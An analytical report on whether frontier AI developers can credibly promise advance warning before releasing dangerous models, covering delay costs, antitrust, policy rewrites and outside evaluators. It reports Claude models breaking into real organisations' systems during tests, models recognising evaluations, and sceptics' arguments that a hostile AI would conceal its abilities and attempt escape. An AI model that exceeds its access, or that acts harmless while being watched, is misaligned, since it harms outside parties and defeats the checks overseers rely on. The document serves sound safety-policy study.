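| One month | Nothing | Rival 12 days ahead | Rival 60 days ahead |
| Three months | 60 days | 48 days | Nothing |
| Six months | 150 days | 138 days | 90 days |

A six-week delay uses up 47% of a three-month lead and 23% of a six-month lead, and it puts a company with a one-month lead behind. It is therefore hardest for a company to wait while its rivals continue when the race is close, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners on safety.

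These figures probably overstate what Anthropic lost. Its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, work it might have had to do later anyway, and its computers could train or run other models during the delay. But safety measures also use resources after a delay ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

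In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through an earlier delay, when it held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. The release of Fable 5 came 105 days after internal use began, but part of that time went into finishing safeguards, so not all of it was extra waiting.

A promise of notice before general release should hurt a company less than a training pause of the same length. A training pause delays the model and probably everything the company builds on it. During a warning window before release, the model is finished and researchers can use it to work on the next one. In a 30-day window, the company loses 30 days of sales, and some customers to faster rivals, but its research need not fall 30 days behind. Notice before internal deployment would hurt more than notice before release, because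 researchers would have to do without the new model.

The progress lost to Amodei's wait is somewhere in between, because research would go on without help from the newest model. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the newest model doubled the speed of research and older ones gave no help, Anthropic would lose 45 days of progress in a 90-day wait. The real loss would be smaller, because the staff could keep using the previous model.

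### When every rival waits

If all the leading developers wait equally long, they keep their relative positions. Suppose company A is ready to release a dangerous model on 1 March and company B will have a similar one ready on 31 March. If both must give 30 days' notice once they are ready, A releases on 31 March and B on 30 April, so A is still 30 days ahead. Both start earning money from their models a month later, and their customers wait a month longer.

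The advantage disappears if B can break the rule unnoticed, because the two models would then come out on the same day. Infobae reported that Altman and Brockman said OpenAI had lost real competitive ground because of the September pause, and that such decisions were hard to make without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. For this reason, Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Outsiders can easily check whether a company gave public notice before a release, but they would need access to its records to check a pause in training.

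The effect of waiting also depends on developers the rule doesn't cover. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If every US company waited six weeks and no Chinese company did, the Americans would lose between 12% and 23% of that lead. One such wait would leave most of the lead intact, but pausing training for six weeks before each new model could erode it further.

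There is little evidence that one company's pause leads others to pause. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies stopped some training in the summer, but each was dealing with incidents involving its own models. In the LessWrong discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one participant argued that a unilateral pause would be irreversible and very unlikely to turn into a global one.

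RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used an example to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. If AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make everyone less safe by stopping while the others carry on. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on a company's opinion of itself, so every developer that believes it is the careful one can use the same argument to keep going.

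### Would an agreement be legal?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint promise to slow down looks similar. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

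The leaders had supported one another in public. When Amodei published the first part of the essay in September, Altman agreed that developers should pace frontier development, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had also told OpenAI's staff the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. But companies can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it, and several released new models within weeks of these statements.

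Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that wait out a period set by Congress are obeying a rule, not making a deal with each other. A single company that promises 30 days' notice of its own releases, whatever its rivals do, also takes less antitrust risk than a group that negotiates a common delay, but it would bear the cost of waiting alone, as in the table above. Antitrust concerns are a reason for regulators to set a shared waiting period, but they don't explain why no company has promised one for itself.

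### Why rivals might not believe a warning

Suppose a leading developer finds evidence that a new kind of model is dangerous and tells its rivals. It can't show them all the evidence without revealing how the model works. The rivals know that the leader would benefit if they slowed down, whether or not the danger is real.

In a hypothetical case, a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. It expects the leader to warn if the danger is real, but also thinks there is a 50% chance of a warning if it is not, because warnings benefit the leader. After a warning, the rival should raise its estimate only to 18% (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50)). If it thought the chance of a false warning was only 5%, the same warning would raise its estimate to 69%. Rivals may therefore not believe a true warning from a developer known for exaggeration.

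Anthropic already has that reputation with some people in government. In October 2025 Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation in a company's own favour. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, writing that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety quoted in the same article, thought the staff were sincere but the company was hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a solvable problem while it keeps building AI.

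The timing of Anthropic's appeals has added to the suspicion. On 4 June 2026 the company called on major developers to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research. Days earlier, it had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). OpenAI had a commercial reason to slow down in September. Siddiqui pointed out that the company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

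The companies answer that caution has cost them money. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

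Both sides may be right, since a company can be worried and also enjoy the attention. Its motives matter most when outsiders have no other evidence. If the company publishes the release date and the kind of danger the system poses, and lets outside testers confirm the danger, a hospital can act on the warning without deciding whether the chief executive is sincere.

### Pressure from shareholders

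Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Some observers had expected a listing to make waiting harder. In August, when OpenAI's largest training run was on hold, Heath (2026) wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that it was hard to imagine a listed company doing the same without a strong market reaction.

Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced its six-week delay, and the shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45. The rise is weak evidence that investors approve of waiting. The price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, so it may have been recovering. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. Investors who had read the prospectus also knew that pretraining would start more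 than a month late.

The delay also didn't take away anything Anthropic was selling. Investors might react very differently if the company had a finished model that customers wanted and withheld it for 30 days while OpenAI sold a similar one. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. That should make it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told, but they could still sell their shares.

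## What evidence would make a promised warning believable

A frontier developer could easily promise 30 days' notice of every dangerous release, but a hospital would then have to decide how far to rely on that promise. The promise is useful only if the developer recognises that a model is dangerous, announces the release, and waits until the announced date, and if the people who need to prepare believe the warning.

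The numbers in this example of how the first three combine are invented, because nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Suppose a developer about to release a dangerous model has a 70% chance of recognising the danger. If it does, it has a 60% chance of announcing the release in advance, and if it announces, an 80% chance of waiting. The chance of a full warning window is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. Although each step is more likely than not, about two in three dangerous releases would come without proper notice. Even if each step had a 90% chance, the chance of a full window would be only 73%.

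On most days the hospital will have received no warning and will have to decide how much that should change its estimate of the risk. Suppose it puts the chance of a dangerous release next month at 10%. With the numbers above, developers announce 42% of dangerous releases (0.7 × 0.6), so silence should lower the hospital's estimate only to about 6%. If they announced 95%, silence would lower it to about 0.6%, and the hospital could reasonably put off some expensive work.

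### Do tests reveal the danger in time?

Developers have been better at recognising hacking abilities before release than other dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both recognised the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra before general release, partly because testers can clearly see whether an attack on a test system has worked.

A public warning about biological risk would be harder to support with evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but found that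 its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

The tests for automated research have also fallen behind the models' abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic's February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the risk was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not consider that adequate support.

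Anthropic's next risk report described its models as of 15 July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that isn't sure whether its models have crossed its own warning threshold will find it hard to announce a date.

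METR's October review of the same risk report covered misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on goals nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, the doubts about detection count against the first condition, because they came from reviewers who accepted Anthropic's conclusion.

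One reason for doubt is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the problem as a limitation and accepts that such awareness may be more common than it believes. It also accepts that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

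Ordinary test design matters too. Anthropic warned in November that small choices, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice, can change results, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A test with one question would also miss a model that handles the first message of a conversation well but gives in by the fifth.

Sometimes a developer already has the evidence but hasn't looked at it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July.

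The scan missed the fourth incident, which happened in January with an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The search was thorough, but by then the incident was seven months old and Opus 4.6 had long been on sale. The discovery also suggests that outside reviewers can help a company recognise a problem even before they report anything.

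### A system that gives no sign

Some sceptics think the first condition would fail completely for the system that matters most. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI with hostile goals would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could learn from. They also don't expect danger to grow in visible steps, writing that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They add that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves. They expect people to get used to each new sign, so that more competent escape attempts will seem like old news by the time they happen.

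The reply to the sceptics is that a test result is enough to open a warning window, even without a disaster or a failed escape. The hacking tests of 2026 detected large jumps in ability before those abilities had harmed anyone outside the companies. Companies also reacted more strongly that year than the sceptics' account suggests, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training after their models broke into other people's systems.

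This works for dangers from people misusing a model, because the model has no reason to hide what it can do. It works much less well against a system that can tell it is being tested and benefits from looking harmless. If the chance of recognising such a system were 5%, the hypothetical total above would fall from 34% to 2.4%. A law based on computing power would also cover this system, but the notice would look the same as the notice for any other system.

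### Costly signals

Suppose the developer does recognise the danger. Outsiders still need some reason to think it will announce the release and wait, and a promise alone is a poor one because it costs nothing to make. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied an idea from the study of international relations to this problem. A *costly signal* is a statement or act for which the sender pays a price, in money, reputation or political support, if it fails to keep its word. (Toner was still on OpenAI's board at the time.)

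The paper distinguishes four ways in which a signal can be costly. Each has a possible equivalent for advance warning:

- **Tying hands.** The sender makes a commitment to an audience that will punish it for backing down. A developer could put a 30-day wait into contracts with its customers.
- **Sunk costs.** The sender pays at the start and can't get the money back. A developer could pay for hospitals to test their systems before a release.
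- **Instalment costs.** The sender keeps paying over time, for example by hosting outside evaluators permanently.
- **Reducible costs.** The sender pays at the start but can recover the cost later through its own actions. Safeguards that slow a model down at first might become cheap to run if the developer keeps working on them.

One of the paper's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until after ChatGPT had come out. A company that cared only about market share would not have given up the chance to be first.

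A promise of advance warning is weak evidence if it is so easy to make that developers who would break it are almost as likely to make it as those who would keep it. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is a keeper, meaning that it would honour a promise of 30 days' notice, and a 50% chance that it is a breaker. Suppose also that 95% of keepers and 90% of breakers would make the promise. After hearing it, the hospital should raise its estimate that the developer is a keeper from 50% to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

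Suppose the developer now does something that 80% of keepers but only 20% of breakers would do, such as depositing a large sum that it forfeits if it releases early. The hospital's estimate rises from 50% to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20), or 80%. The size of the change depends on the ratio of these two percentages, so even a very expensive act is no evidence if breakers would do it just as often as keepers.

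A second act with the same ratio would raise the estimate to 94%, but only if the two acts were independent. If a developer did both for the publicity, the second would add little.

Amodei has argued that Anthropic sends many signals of this kind. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, publicly asked what Anthropic really was and listed conduct that seemed to conflict with its stated worries, including $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on automating its own research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints Amodei's reply, which lists things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, and Amodei admits that people could find an ulterior motive for each item.

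Three of the items show how differently such acts count as evidence:

- Anthropic's filters for biology block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. This shows that Anthropic will annoy paying customers for the sake of safety, month after month. It says little about whether the company would stick to a date.
- Anthropic refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. That costs it revenue, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead might do the same, so the ratio may be close to one.
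- Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from general customers until June. This is the closest to a warning window, but a less scrupulous company might also have waited while the safeguards were unfinished.

These acts are better evidence than a promise, though none of them involved holding back a finished product until an announced date.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A promise is also weaker if the developer can change it. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if necessary, whatever its rivals did.

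According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's commitments allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This made all of the commitments depend on what other companies did.

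Version 3.0 removed the language about pausing and divided the safeguards into two lists. Anthropic commits to the first, which includes its existing protections against biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. The second sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the protection of model weights against theft by governments to this list. It also added the risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which it describes as nonbinding.

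Anthropic's main defence was that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping while others carry on. Some of the strictest security it had once envisaged was also beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND that found stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it preferred to restructure the policy openly before reaching those security levels, rather than define them so loosely that compliance was easy.

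Anthropic had another reason, which applies directly to warning windows. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A promise to wait 60 days after finding a model dangerous would give a developer the same incentive not to make that finding, as would a law with the same trigger.

GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but later came to agree with most of it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its commitment to pause and follow through, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they thought was best. They still expected the change to make unsafe deployment more likely. But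 they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so some informed outsiders had already discounted the promise.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. The policy asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He worries most that the policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. He acknowledges the fair objection that letting the government decide would give officials an arbitrary veto.

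GovAI is right that an honest withdrawal is better than a secret breach. But a hospital that had relied on the promise would be equally unprepared either way, so Mowshowitz's point matters more for advance warning. The old policy did some good while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build the biological weapons filters it switched on in May 2025. A promise of notice could likewise get a company to set up the right procedures, even if it later dropped the promise.

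Mowshowitz says he would take a commitment more seriously if Anthropic could change it only through a slower, clearly defined procedure. For a promise of advance warning, the obvious procedure is to require notice before the promise changes. A developer could promise 30 days' notice of dangerous releases and 60 days' notice before withdrawing that promise. A company that wanted to release a model quickly would then gain nothing by rewriting its policy first.

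### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

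OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old escape clause in one important way, because they apply only once a rival has released something, while Anthropic could have acted on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI decides whether it has met its own conditions, and its clause requires no minimum time between the public acknowledgement and the change.

Suppose OpenAI's framework also promised 30 days' notice, and the same clause covered that promise. OpenAI announces on 1 March that it will release a model on 31 March. On 10 March, a rival releases a similar model with weak safeguards and no notice. OpenAI could then acknowledge the change and release its own model on 11 March. That might be reasonable, since a dangerous model is already available and defenders could use OpenAI's. However, the hospital planned for 30 days but had only nine before the first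 dangerous model appeared.

If every company's promise lets it cut the notice period after a rival's release, the least careful company sets the notice period for all of them. A developer could reduce this problem by stating in advance which parts of its promise it would keep even then. For example, it might shorten the wait to ten days but never drop it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders would have less need to trust a developer if someone independent could see what it was doing. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. It argued that it can't publish all its safety evidence, because some would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

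Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as the company's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, with only METR in the top tier. Middle-tier evaluators can publish without approval, but those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission.

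OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | They publish independently |
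| What the company can hold back | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model design | Confidential information |
| Delay | No general right reported | OpenAI can request one |

The right to request a delay could make a report useless as an advance warning. If an assessor wanted to report on 1 March that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model on 15 March, a two-week delay would hold the report until the day of the release. At Anthropic the more important limit is confidentiality. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that binding agreements cover the METR team, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. METR can say publicly that Anthropic cut too much from a report, but not what the company cut. The reported categories that Anthropic can remove don't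 include release dates, but that doesn't mean METR may announce one.

METR's two autumn reviews indicate how long outside assessment takes. They appeared 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August. By then the models they assessed were more than three months old. METR did that work under earlier arrangements, and a team on the premises should be quicker. The terms of the October review also allowed Anthropic to veto publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues write that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

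Anthropic used its rights much more heavily in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

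In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence about risk as possible. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks there is little to verify yet, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove and there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might escape human control. She therefore argues that evaluators should produce new evidence and show it to outside scientists, who could also judge whether the evaluators are competent.

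A warning window would be unusually easy to verify. An evaluator who knows the release schedule only has to check whether the company gave notice of a model before releasing it, and can report the answer without revealing anything about the model's design. The evaluator could publish a short statement each month confirming that the company had no undisclosed date for releasing a model above its danger threshold. If the statement did not appear, outsiders would know that something had changed. Neither company's published terms include such a statement.

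Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies grant access at their own discretion, and that evaluators are far less independent than bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares its own evaluators. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, a developer planning to break a promise could first end an evaluator's access, though the evaluator's departure would itself be a kind of warning.

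An outside evaluator can have early access to a model without being able to warn people about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The trial covered 16 February to 16 March, which included the first three weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, but the public first heard of that model through the leak on 26 March.

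### Employees who speak out

Employees usually know about a planned release before any evaluator does, because they prepare it. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, including the system card for Astra. Robinson resigned that autumn and publicly criticised the industry's approach to safety, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Someone in that job would know the release date, the test results and any plan to skip a waiting period.

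But Robinson gave the warning when leaving the job, and it was about the companies' culture. It gave the public reason to worry about OpenAI in general, but a hospital could not have used it to prepare for a particular model on a particular day. To give a warning that specific, an employee would have to disclose confidential plans before the release and would probably lose a very well-paid job. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers the same week. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals are unlikely to have made their colleagues feel more secure.

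California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The protection is poorly suited to a broken promise of notice. An employee who reports that the company has violated its own published framework is protected, but a plan to release a model too early is not yet a violation. The employee would instead have to argue that the model was a specific and substantial danger, which the tests often leave unclear. The law also protects reports to officials, but officials don't have to pass them on to the public. An employee who told a newspaper could not rely on the law in the same way.

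An employee is most likely to reveal a secret release plan in time, because they can send a message in minutes, while an evaluator's report takes weeks. A developer that wanted people to trust its promise could write into employment contracts that staff may tell the public about any release that breaks the promised notice period, before or after it happens.

### Contracts and bonds

A developer could also make early release expensive. It might promise 30 days' notice in a contract with an association of hospitals and agree to pay damages if it releases a covered model sooner. Or it could post a *bond*, a sum that a third party holds and returns only if the developer keeps its promise.

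A bond is attractive as a signal because it costs a developer little if it keeps its promise and much more if it doesn't. If releasing 30 days early would bring in an extra $10 million a day, the bond would have to exceed $300 million to outweigh the gain. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would make no difference. Enforcement would be fairly simple, since anyone can see when a model goes on sale.

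A contract or bond doesn't help if the developer never admits that the model is dangerous. The promise would therefore have to cover every model above a certain size, or let an outside tester decide whether a model is dangerous. The table shows what each kind of evidence could add and whether it existed in early December 2026.

| Evidence | What it would show | How a developer could fake or escape it | Does it exist? |
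|---|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | Whether the developer has held back models at a cost to itself | Wait when waiting is cheap, or present an ordinary delay as caution | Partly: several delays, but no announced waiting period for a dangerous model |
| Published date | Exactly what the developer has promised, so that anyone can check it | Move the date, rewrite the policy or define "deployment" narrowly | Not as a commitment to advance notice |
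| Contract | That someone outside can claim damages for early release | Choose a friendly partner, or include broad exceptions | No public example; the US testing agreements have no known duty to wait |
| Legal penalty | That breaking the promise has a price the developer didn't choose | Treat a small fine as a business cost, or remove the promise from its framework first | Partly: California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but no framework promises a window |
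| Outside access | Whether the danger and the release plans match what the developer tells the public | Limit the scope, remove evidence, delay publication or end the access | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI, but with no known duty to announce planned releases |
| Financial bond | That the developer expects to keep its word | Post too little, or never classify a model as dangerous | No public example |
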